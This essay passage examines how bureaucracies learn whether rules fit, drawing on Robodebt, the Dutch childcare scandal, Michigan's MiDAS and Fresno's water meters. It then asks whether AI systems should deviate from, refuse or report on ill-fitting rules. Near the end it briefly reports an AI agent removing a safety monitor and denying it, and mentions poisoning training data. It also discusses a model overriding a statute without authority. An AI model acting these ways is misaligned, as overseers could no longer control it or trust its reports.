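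An agency can lose little accuracy if it draws lots only for borderline cases. Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, aiming to offer help to the quarter most at risk of staying out of work for a year. Among the quarter with the highest predicted risk, about 63 percent did remain unemployed that long. When the researchers instead gave half the places to the people at highest risk and drew lots for the other half among people near the cut-off, the figure fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

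Their case for lotteries rests mainly on fairness, and they mention only briefly that always choosing the same people can prevent decision-makers from learning. But an agency could also use a lottery near the cut-off to compare what happens to similar people with and without help, as long as it accounted for their different odds of being chosen. An agency worried about self-confirming predictions could similarly send some inspectors to randomly chosen places that its model rates as low-risk, or have staff review a random sample of automated decisions.

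### Is it fair to learn from luck?

Accidental variation between officials is also unequal treatment. In Suffolk County, a first-time defendant could get a criminal record because a strict prosecutor was on duty that day. Prosecutors had been treating similar people differently for more than a decade before researchers published the results, too late to help the defendants who had faced a strict prosecutor.

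A trial also treats similar people differently, but the agency can announce it, limit how long it lasts, stop once the answer is clear and give everyone the same odds. Officials' inconsistency doesn't guarantee equal odds. Jain and colleagues reject it as a substitute for a lottery because social biases concentrate the bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups. Florida's racially unequal speeding discounts are an example of this.

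Jain and colleagues, however, would not allow lotteries in criminal justice, because defendants are not competing for a scarce good and each is entitled to a judgement on their own case. By that standard, a prosecutor should not toss a coin to decide whom to charge, although assigning prosecutors by rota had a similar effect on borderline defendants in Suffolk County. An office could instead introduce a new policy in some courts a few months before others and compare them in the meantime. Defendants in different courts would be treated differently for a while, but everyone in the same court would face the same policy.

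### Options nobody has tried

All these methods measure average effects, which can conceal how a rule affects the people it fits worst. If a rule helps 98 percent of claimants a little and badly harms the other 2 percent, researchers may conclude from a trial that it works. They can study smaller groups separately, but only if they know which groups to look for and the agency has recorded who belongs to them.

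The methods also compare only options that someone is already using or has decided to test. Before cannabis warnings became common in Britain, for example, comparing strict and lenient officers might have shown whether arrests or informal leniency led to less reoffending, but it could have shown very little about formal warnings, because hardly any officers were giving them.

A central team can also think of new options, as the police chiefs who introduced the warnings did, but it may not know what people need. The Israeli city where social workers campaigned for help with women's employment could not have learned that this service was missing just by comparing the services it already had.

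## Does strict automated application expose bad rules?

Comparisons between officials can miss the people a rule hurts most, but those people may complain. The more strictly an agency applies a bad rule, the more such people there will be. On this view, officials who quietly soften the rule help to keep it in force, because the people they spare have no reason to demand its repeal. In 1869, US President Ulysses Grant said he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than "their stringent execution". This exposure hypothesis is the main rival to the argument that rules need variation to improve.

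In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren gives a political reason to take seriously the idea that strict automated application exposes bad rules. A strict law satisfies the activists who wanted it, while lax enforcement spares the larger number of voters with moderate views. Van Doren calls this "optimal hypocrisy" and gives the example of a highway in suburban Maryland, where anyone who kept to the 55 mph limit would risk being hit from behind. If cameras fined every driver who exceeded the limit, the arrangement would probably collapse, and drivers might demand a higher one.

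Strict automated application has exposed faults, but governments have not always corrected them. Australia kept a faulty method of calculating benefit debts for almost three years after a public outcry. Fresno, California, suspended its water fines the day after a trial of automated enforcement ended. The people affected in Australia were benefit recipients, while wealthy households were among those who complained most in Fresno.

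### What the two views predict

Suppose a rule wrongly denies a benefit to 1,000 people a year. Two percent of those who lose out complain publicly, and ministers change the rule after 40 complaints. Strict application produces 20 complaints a year, so the rule changes after two years. If officials quietly help 600 of the 1,000, there are only 8 complaints a year and the change takes five years. The officials' help delays the change, as the exposure hypothesis predicts. But 2,000 people lose the benefit before the change in both cases, so strict application doesn't reduce the number harmed.

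Strict application reduces the number of people harmed if people forget old complaints. Suppose ministers act only when they receive 15 complaints within a year. Under strict application, this takes nine months, and 750 people lose out in that time. If frontline staff quietly help some people, complaints never reach 15 in a year, and the rule keeps harming 400 people annually. After two years it has harmed 800 people, more than under strict application.

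Reports from officials change the result again. If officials reported 7 percent of the 600 cases in which they helped someone, the same share that the hospital nurses reported, ministers would receive 42 reports a year as well as the 8 complaints. If ministers took both equally seriously, the total would reach the original threshold of 40 in under ten months, after the rule had harmed 320 people.

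The two views therefore differ over who will draw attention to a bad rule and how soon. The exposure hypothesis predicts that the people harmed and their lawyers, along with journalists, will do so shortly after strict application begins. The argument for variation predicts that frontline staff will notice the problem first, and that an agency that no longer lets them act on it will correct the rule late. Both predict that automating a bad rule will harm many people early, because software applies it to every case at once.

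Either way, a lot depends on what share of the people harmed complain. If only 0.2 percent do, strict application takes 20 years to produce 40 complaints, and the rule harms 20,000 people in that time.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. How much a person could receive depended on their fortnightly income, but the tax office held annual figures. When the two did not match and the person had not explained why, the Department of Human Services spread the annual income evenly over the year.

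Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and correctly report no income while on benefit for the other half. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore shows $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing, and the department demands money they do not owe.

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but not often. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), which condenses a later public inquiry's findings, officials usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. Robodebt made averaging routine and left recipients to disprove the debts.

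The government could find the fault without strict application. In 2014, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the law. That same year, the Department of Human Services found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand. Yet the proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

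#### What the software did and what people did

The use of income averaging increased greatly before the scheme went online, when staff began running a manual version in July 2015. An online system took over much of their work in July 2016. In a pilot of the manual process, about 60 percent of recipients had not responded when the department tried to contact them, so a system that averaged the income of anyone who did not explain a mismatch was bound to average many people's incomes.

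Public criticism increased in December 2016, five months after the online system started, and was intense by January. The manual version had run for a year without a comparable outcry. This contrast is the best evidence for the exposure hypothesis in the Australian case, but the department was also pursuing more people by then, so the public may have been reacting more to the scheme's scale than to its automation.

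In 2017 the minister responsible restored a manual step before the system could average someone's income, and the department renamed the programme, but officials were still supposed to use averaging. The inquiry also found that the government had used the media to attack its critics and had singled out recipients who complained, which would have discouraged others from coming forward. By July 2017 the minister knew that the families of at least two people who had died by suicide considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

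#### Warnings that changed nothing

Frontline staff saw the problem too. From early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor, a help desk and more senior managers. In January 2017 the department's secretary told staff by email that nothing had changed in how it assessed income. Taylor replied that the secretary was "being misled", The Canberra Times reports. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the inquiry that the way debts arose seemed "bizarre or magical". Staff who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended, according to Bannister's *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

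As the argument for variation expects, these officials noticed that the method did not fit and told people with more authority. The process failed when managers dismissed what they heard.

Appeals failed at a similar point, even when claimants won. From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions, according to *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a statement by Shorten, the minister then responsible for government services. The department rejected the tribunal's reasoning and carried on. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. The manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read an important ruling from 2017. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions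 the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but did not change the method, much as a workaround in a hospital solves one patient's problem without fixing the cause. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a better chance of stopping the scheme, but the inquiry found that the two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office.

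#### The court case and the compensation

Lawyers finally forced a correction in 2019. Victoria Legal Aid brought a challenge in the Federal Court, but the department cancelled the claimant's debt before the court could rule on it. The lawyers then brought a second case for another claimant, Deanna Amato. In November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, records that in 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised.

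*Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million.

Compensation took much longer than refunds. The government paid about $112 million in 2022 to settle a class action, calculating the payments much like interest on the money people had repaid. About 44 percent of recipients got $100 or less, according to Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022). The class action's lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after more evidence emerged, and the government agreed to a new settlement.

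The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides another $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). People who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. About 125,000 people registered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which appears to include the debts it refunded or cancelled.

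The evidence came from the Robodebt Royal Commission, an independent inquiry that could compel witnesses to testify. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (July 2023) makes 57 recommendations, including better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. That November, the government accepted the 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

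Even this much exposure did not resolve the wider problem. In a later report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined whether two agencies had acted lawfully when they used automated processes to cancel job seekers' payments. The concern was again that computer systems did not match the intent of the legislation.

Robodebt is an imperfect test of the exposure hypothesis because the scheme departed from the statute. The statute required officials to use fortnightly income, and applying it strictly would have protected people. The case shows how long an unlawful practice can survive after staff, claimants, a tribunal and the press have exposed it. If the law had clearly allowed the practice, lawyers would have had no case against it, and it might have lasted longer.

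### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance, paid part of the cost themselves, and had to be able to prove what they had paid. If they could not prove they had paid the full amount, the tax authority demanded back the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this harsh reading of the law for years.

Suppose a family has childcare costs of €12,000 and receives a benefit of €10,000. The parents should contribute €2,000 but can prove only €1,500. Under the all-or-nothing reading, such a family had to repay all €10,000. If the authority had instead based the benefit on the €11,500 of costs the parents could prove, they would have owed about €420.

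#### Who applied the rule harshly

From 2013 the tax authority used a predictive model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. But the model was not the source of the all-or-nothing reading, and it did not determine how much a family had to repay.

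Officials made many of the harshest decisions without automation. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Many of the parents had a migration background. Officials asked the families for evidence, often without explaining what was missing, and then reclaimed the money.

The Dutch parliament had written a law with little explicit room for leniency, and after a fraud involving Bulgarian nationals made the news in 2013, its members pressed the government to be tougher. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Appeals strengthened the rule, because each time parents lost, the tax authority had another ruling to rely on and lower courts had another reason to follow it. The tax authority could say that it was obeying the courts, whereas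 the Australian department ignored the tribunal rulings that claimants won.

#### The warning and the correction

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo about the families whose payments had stopped in 2014. She concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also criticised the treatment of these families and recommended compensation.

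Pressure grew mainly because a few people persisted. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, had represented affected parents for years. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL investigated, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its position. It ruled that the law did not require the tax authority to demand everything back, and that it could set the benefit in proportion to the costs parents had paid.

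The wording of the law had not changed, so the same court could presumably have read it this way earlier. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the court accepted that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee report published in December 2020, had already blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. Parliament also wrote proportionality into the law and added a hardship clause. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

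This gives some support to the exposure hypothesis. If officials had quietly accepted missing receipts, parents might never have brought the cases that led the court to reconsider. But the authority applied the rule strictly for at least five years before the change, and for more than two of those years it did not act on a clear internal warning. Meanwhile, many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

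This case also shows that uniform application does not require automation. Officials and judges can apply a rule consistently and harshly when the law, their managers and public opinion all push them that way. Any caseworkers who wanted to be lenient were too few, or too quiet, to change how the authority treated most families.

### False fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan corrected its software faster than it compensated the people the software had harmed. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' records with information from employers. When the records did not match, MiDAS could send questions to a claimant's online account. Many claimants no longer checked these accounts, and the system treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. In some cases it also spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt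 did. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment.

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. It then reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. Findings made partly by staff were also often wrong, so the software was not the only cause.

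In the MiDAS case, exposure did lead to rule changes. By the end of 2017, the legislature had lowered the penalties and barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. The penalties predated MiDAS, but it took thousands of false accusations to make them a political issue. But the state did not agree to a $20 million settlement until 2022, after its supreme court had let claimants sue for damages.

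### Water meters and traffic cameras

Benefit claimants are a minority, and many people readily believe that claimants have done something wrong. People react differently when automated enforcement affects most households in a city.

#### An experiment in Fresno

Fresno limits the days and hours when residents may water their lawns in summer. In 2016, 68 percent of households broke the rules at least once, but the city's five part-time "water cops" punished only 0.4 percent of violations. The city already had smart meters that recorded every home's water use. In 2018, Browne, Gazze and colleagues worked with the city to test what would happen if it used the meters to enforce the rules (*Man vs. Machine*, 2023).

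The researchers randomly assigned households to either automated enforcement or the usual inspections, and analysed data from 88,904 of them. The city could not tell from a meter whether water was going to a sprinkler or a shower, so it assumed that anyone using more than a certain amount in an hour was watering outdoors. The researchers set this threshold at 300, 500 or 700 gallons. They also varied the fines, which were either the normal amount, half of it or a quarter of it. A first violation brought only a warning.

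In the three months of the trial, the share of households fined rose from 0.1 percent under inspections to 14.3 percent under automated enforcement. Violations fell by 17 percent and water use by about 3 percent. Complaints and disputes rose by 1,102 percent. The city received so many calls in July that it suspended penalties for 12 days in August to catch up.

Lower fines barely changed how many people called, but higher thresholds reduced calls. Residents therefore seem to have objected more to being caught than to the size of the fine. Even among households that had received a warning, those with automated enforcement were about 50 percent more likely to call. Some said their meters were faulty or objected to the city's use of their data, and some council members worried about "Big Brother" policies.

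Automated enforcement reduced water use by a similar percentage among richer and poorer households, but wealthy households and heavy water users made a disproportionate share of the extra complaint calls. Browne and colleagues presume that these groups also led the political resistance, though the call data cannot show who lobbied the council.

The city suspended fines the day after the trial ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to relax the rule by halving the maximum fine to $100, allowing more hours of watering and raising the threshold to 400 gallons an hour. In the same vote, it banned fines based on meter readings and so returned to the inspections that had caught almost nobody.

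This is roughly what the exposure hypothesis predicts, and it happened within months. But Browne and colleagues take no position on whether the watering rules were good. California was prone to drought, and they estimate that citywide enforcement would have saved 394 million gallons a year. Strict application showed that the rules were unpopular with people who had broken them, but this does not show that the rules were bad.

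#### Cameras on the road

Traffic cameras provoke similar opposition, but it has often led to the cameras' removal rather than a change in the traffic rules. Houston, Texas, began using red-light cameras in 2006, and voters rejected them in a 2010 referendum. Texas banned such cameras statewide in 2019 but kept the rule against running red lights. Drivers presumably accepted the rule and objected to how the city enforced it, or to paying the fines.

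In France, protesters helped change a speed limit. The government lowered the limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h in July 2018. During the "yellow vest" protests that began that autumn, people damaged or disabled about 60 percent of the country's speed cameras, according to the interior minister. In late 2019 parliament let local authorities restore the old limit. The cameras were only one cause of the protests, along with fuel taxes and the cost of living.

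Such disputes may become more common. *Ideal Enforcement* (Smith, Michael and Ehsani, 2024) uses traffic law as an example of how automated and private enforcement could greatly increase overall enforcement.

### Does exposure depend on who is harmed?

The table measures the time from the start of strict application, or the earliest clear example of it, to the first major correction.

| Case | Time to correction | Who forced it | What changed |
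|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over four years (2015–2019) | Claimants and legal aid lawyers | The calculation method, but not the statute's income test |
| Dutch childcare benefit | At least five years (2014–2019) | Parents, a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament | The court's reading of the law, then the law |
| MiDAS | About two years (2013–2015) | Claimants, a trade union and their lawyers | The automated process, then the law |
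| Fresno water meters | Under three months (2018) | Residents who complained to the city | Fines at first, then both the rule and its enforcement |
| Houston red-light cameras | Four years (2006–2010) | Voters | Only the enforcement |

Political influence probably explains part of the difference. In Fresno, automated enforcement cost the average household $2.35 more a month, and residents had it stopped almost immediately. Robodebt's victims faced average debts of about $4,000 and had to go to court. Fresno's residents could call a council member who wanted their votes and, unlike Robodebt's victims, had not been accused of cheating the taxpayer.

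Influence is only one explanation. Fresno's scheme was a trial with a fixed end, which gave the city an easy time to stop. The city also had little money at stake, since a summer of citywide fines would have raised about $807,000. The Australian government had counted on large savings from Robodebt and would have had to find them elsewhere if it ended the scheme. Houston's drivers took about as long to get rid of the cameras as Australian claimants took to end averaging, even though drivers are numerous and can vote. The comparison would be more convincing with cases that differed only in who was harmed.

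The five cases are also a biased sample, because all of them ended in a correction that made the news. An agency could be applying an equally bad rule to a few hundred people a year without anyone outside hearing of it. Those people may not know that others have had the same experience, or may be afraid to object, as some of the Southwark tenants were.

Even if strict application exposes bad rules, a government would need a strong reason to apply a rule strictly just to test it. W. Robert Thomas, a legal scholar, argues that the state has an obligation not to enforce its laws to the maximum, because doing so would be inefficient, oppressive and self-defeating. The Australian and Dutch cases add a practical objection. The people harmed in exposing the fault were among those least able to withstand it, and others had already reported the fault without harming anyone. An agency that had listened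 to Taylor or Palmen could have corrected its practice years earlier.

Doris, who was too ill to claim Universal Credit on time, would be easy to overlook. If every official refuses her 18 days, strict application exposes the problem with the backdating limit only if she complains and someone connects her complaint with similar ones. People who have just recovered from a long illness are unlikely to call a minister's office in large numbers, and the sums are small enough that most of them will give up.

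## Can AI systems recognise when a rule should give way?

Some AI systems can. A rule-coded system recognises only the exceptions people wrote into it. A predictive model can learn the exceptions officials made in the past, along with their prejudices. A language model can read a rule, work out what it is for, and explain why a case falls outside that purpose.

It is harder to say what a model should do once it has found a case the rule does not fit. It could deviate from the rule, refuse to decide, or apply the rule and report the problem. The last option is usually best, because a model that deviates may do so in thousands of cases without anyone having agreed to change the rule.

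### What each kind of system can notice

Suppose DWP used a rule-coded system for Doris, who was too ill to claim Universal Credit for seven weeks. Nothing in the code represents the reason for helping people who are ill, so the software would refuse the 18 days that fall outside the limit, as it would for anyone else. Designers could add an instruction to send cases of long illness to an official, but only if they had noticed the problem themselves.

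A predictive model might do better if officials had often made exceptions to the limit. If they had quietly treated old phone calls as claims, a model trained on their decisions could learn that people with a call on file usually get paid. It would copy the exception without the reason for it, and might extend it to someone who had called about something else. Similarly, a model trained on Florida's speeding tickets could learn to give white drivers more discounts. A model could not learn from exceptions that officials kept out of the file, and if it were later trained on its own decisions, that could reinforce its mistakes.

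A language model could read regulation 26 and Doris's letter and point out that the limit works against the people who were ill longest. It could also read DWP's staff memo and see that the department had accepted this result. A thoughtful official could reasonably conclude that hers is still a misfit case or that it isn't, and so could the model.

### Describing facts and judging violations

People are more lenient when they judge whether someone has broken a rule than when they only describe the facts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meals policy, a list of dogs allowed in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

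The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or short texts for each code. For every item, 20 people recruited online said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any feature. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Since the rules depended only on those features, the two methods should have given the same results.

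In all four settings, the descriptions led to more recorded violations than the direct judgements did. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5 percent of the comments and 37.8 percent of the meals, rising to 63 percent of the meals that the people describing them disagreed about.

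A gap of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose 11 of 20 people describe a medium-sized dog as large, but only 8 of another 20 say it breaks a rule against large dogs. If the majority decides, the dog has to leave when people are asked to describe it, but can stay when they are asked whether it breaks the rule.

Lack of context does not seem to explain the whole gap between descriptions and judgements. An outfit can be revealing for an office and ordinary for a party, but a significant gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what setting the items were for. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge because a wrong judgement could harm somebody, whereas a wrong description is only inaccurate.

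The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of answers. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptions were more likely to report violations where people had seen none. Training on descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training answers would have. For forum comments, using a larger model improved accuracy by 2.12 percent, while training the small model on direct judgements improved it by 5.54 percent.

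The model results are dated because they come from small classifiers that learned each task from a couple of thousand examples. An agency today would more likely use a general language model, but it would face a similar choice. It could ask the model only whether Doris was ill on certain dates and let ordinary code decide the claim, or it could ask whether she could reasonably have claimed sooner. Current models may not show the gap that people did, so the agency would need to test both questions on the same files.

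The study also has limited relevance to deviation, because Balagopalan and colleagues did not ask anyone whether a clear rule should give way. Someone who declines to call a medium-sized dog large is interpreting a vague word in the dog's favour.

### A language model as an appeal judge

Judges sometimes respond to things that the law tells them to ignore. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether a language model does the same. They took an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges and repeated it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, because the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

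Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded in much the same way in the earlier experiment, while the judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked, and they called it "a formalist judge".

A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. The experiment cannot settle which. A sympathetic defendant is not evidence that a precedent has failed, and a judge who treats a likeable defendant better for the same acts is behaving somewhat like Florida's officers. A better test of whether a model can recognise when a precedent doesn't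 fit would keep the defendant the same and vary whether the precedent still served its purpose. The experiment also had only about eight judges for each version.

GPT-4o is several generations old, so its formalism is weak evidence about the models an agency would use now. Posner has since said in a lecture that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

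### What current models can do

Current language models can explain what a regulation is for, apply open terms such as "reasonable" to unforeseen facts, and argue for or against an exception. It is less clear how reliably they can tell a case the rule does not fit from one that is merely sad. Two sets of tests from 2026 cover related skills.

*NormWorlds-CF* (2026) tests formal reasoning with problems made up of facts, rules, and priorities that determine which rule applies when rules conflict. An ordinary program computes the correct answer, so no language model has to grade another. The test can show whether a model follows written exceptions correctly, but not whether it would notice a missing exception, because the program works out the correct answer only from the rules it was given.

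*NormGym* (2026) tests something closer to what a new recruit has to learn. Seven language-model agents tried to work out 50 norms through interaction. After each of 200 steps, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the agent's current belief with the true norm and scored it from 1 to 7. Thirty people generally agreed with a sample of the scores, but they saw each score and its explanation first, which may have made them more likely to agree. An agent that did well would have learned what people around it expect, but it would still have to decide what to do when that expectation conflicts with a written rule.

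Telling a model to apply the law strictly does not remove the need for judgement. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen criticise the idea that judges can make their rulings more objective by using language models to find evidence of what legal words mean. An article in Lawfare makes a similar argument about the American constitution. In a benefits office, someone still has to choose the model, write its instructions and decide which documents it sees, and any of these choices could change the answer.

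### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

The document sets limits on that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed comparison of the old and new versions, quotes a passage on two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the person may have missed and leave the decision to them, and to treat instructions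 from developers and from OpenAI itself the same way. The model should also flag its disagreements and not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step.

These ideas are partly old. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already had a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions, and Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An agency would most want examples for claims like Doris's.

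The chain of command would also have to be adapted for a benefits office. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing applications within them, and users directing the work within both. The agency or its contractor would be the developer, and a caseworker might be the user. Doris would usually be neither, so she could not give the model instructions, although OpenAI asks models to attend to the circumstances of the people their work affects.

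Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026 and opened it to public consultation. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

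OpenAI puts more weight on judgement and Microsoft on staying within the rules, but they would probably agree about Doris. Regulation 26 addresses her case and sets a maximum, so paying the 18 days would count as a workaround under Microsoft's draft and as the model substituting its own judgement under OpenAI's. They might differ more over an excuse that a rule neither lists nor excludes, because OpenAI's approach seems to give a model more room for judgement there.

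Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Microsoft's draft has not yet shaped a model.

### Should a model deviate, refuse or report?

The agency in the earlier numerical example decides 10,000 cases a year, of which 200 are misfits. Suppose it uses a language model that recognises 90 percent of the misfits but mistakes 5 percent of the ordinary cases for misfits. The model would pick out 180 misfits and 490 ordinary cases. These figures are invented. The table shows what would happen to the 670 cases.

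| What the model does | Misfits put right at once | Mistaken exceptions | Cases waiting for a person | Reports to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviates and records nothing | 180 | 490 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses to decide and gives no reason | 0 | 0 | 670 | 0 |
| Applies the rule and reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 670 |

Almost three-quarters of the deviations are mistakes, even though the model is right about 95 percent of ordinary cases, because ordinary cases are so much more common than misfits. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of ordinary cases as misfits, it would make 49 mistaken exceptions, and nearly four in five of its deviations would be justified. An agency therefore needs to know how often a model flags ordinary cases as misfits, as well as how many real misfits it finds.

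#### Deviating

The 180 people whose cases the rule does not fit have a good argument for letting the model deviate. They need the right decision now, and reporting the problem may achieve nothing. Colleen Taylor in Australia and Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands both reported serious problems to managers who did not act. Frontline officials have often softened rules for the people they deal with, and a model that never deviates would end that relief. A model allowed to deviate might do so more fairly than officials do, by making the same exception in every similar case and recording its reasons.

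But making an exception in every similar case is close to making a new rule. An official who pays Doris for her 18 days leaves the limit on backdating in force for other claimants. If a model pays everyone in her position, the limit no longer applies to people with long illnesses, even though no minister has decided to exempt them.

A single model's mistakes are also likely to resemble one another. A hundred officials would make 490 mistaken exceptions for different reasons, whereas a model might make most of them for people who mention stress in their letters. An auditor could find that pattern more easily than a hundred separate habits, but until then it would affect the whole group. Claimants' advisers might learn which words win exceptions. Outsiders could also try to influence the model. A speaker on a Harvard Law School panel cited research by Google computer scientists in which someone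 could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

The model also lacks the authority to set a statute aside. The San Francisco officials who issued marriage licences to same-sex couples had a stronger claim to that authority because they acted for an elected mayor, but the court still ruled against them.

This objection does not apply where the law grants discretion. For example, a model that accepted an unlisted excuse for missing a US Social Security deadline would still be applying the rule. Whether the agency may let software exercise that discretion alone is a separate legal question.

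The literal reading of a rule is not always the most predictable one. An adviser can now tell a claimant how far back Universal Credit will pay, but could not if a model might make an exception. However, some of the West Point students' strictest programs issued hundreds of speeding tickets for one commute, which few drivers would predict. People can plan best around the ordinary, sensible reading of a rule, and a language model may be better than rule-coded software at finding that reading.

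#### Refusing

A model can leave a claim undecided instead of refusing it. This avoids a wrong decision, but the claimant gets no money until a person takes over. If the agency has already cut the staff who would do that, 670 people are left waiting.

Refusal makes most sense when an instruction conflicts with a higher rule, such as a statute. A language model with access to the Australian statute, for example, could have detected that Robodebt's income averaging conflicted with it and declined to raise the debts. But a model could also misread a statute and stop lawful payments in every office on the same day, so an agency would need someone who could quickly check the model's reading.

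#### Reporting

The hospital nurses often did not report problems because they lacked time, but a language model can write a report in seconds. In the example, the model gives the agency 180 correct reports of cases that the rule does not fit, compared with the 19 signals that came earlier from officials' notes and claimants' appeals.

The 490 mistaken reports make the other 180 harder to use. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 670 reports would take staff 223 hours a year. They could save time by having the model group similar reports, though the grouping might hide a rare problem. Managers might also ignore all the reports, as the Australian department ignored tribunal decisions.

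Reporting a problem with a rule does not, on its own, help the person whose case prompted the report. In Doris's case, the model could pay for the days the regulation allows, explain that only the limit prevents it from paying for the rest, and tell her how to appeal. It could report the problem to DWP at the same time. Where the rule allows a different decision, the model could send the file to an official before any refusal takes effect.

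The agency also has to be able to trust the reports. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. If a benefits model changed a claim date and described the file as routine, the agency would be in the same position as if an official had done so. Staff would have to check some of the model's decisions against the original evidence, including files in which it reported nothing unusual.

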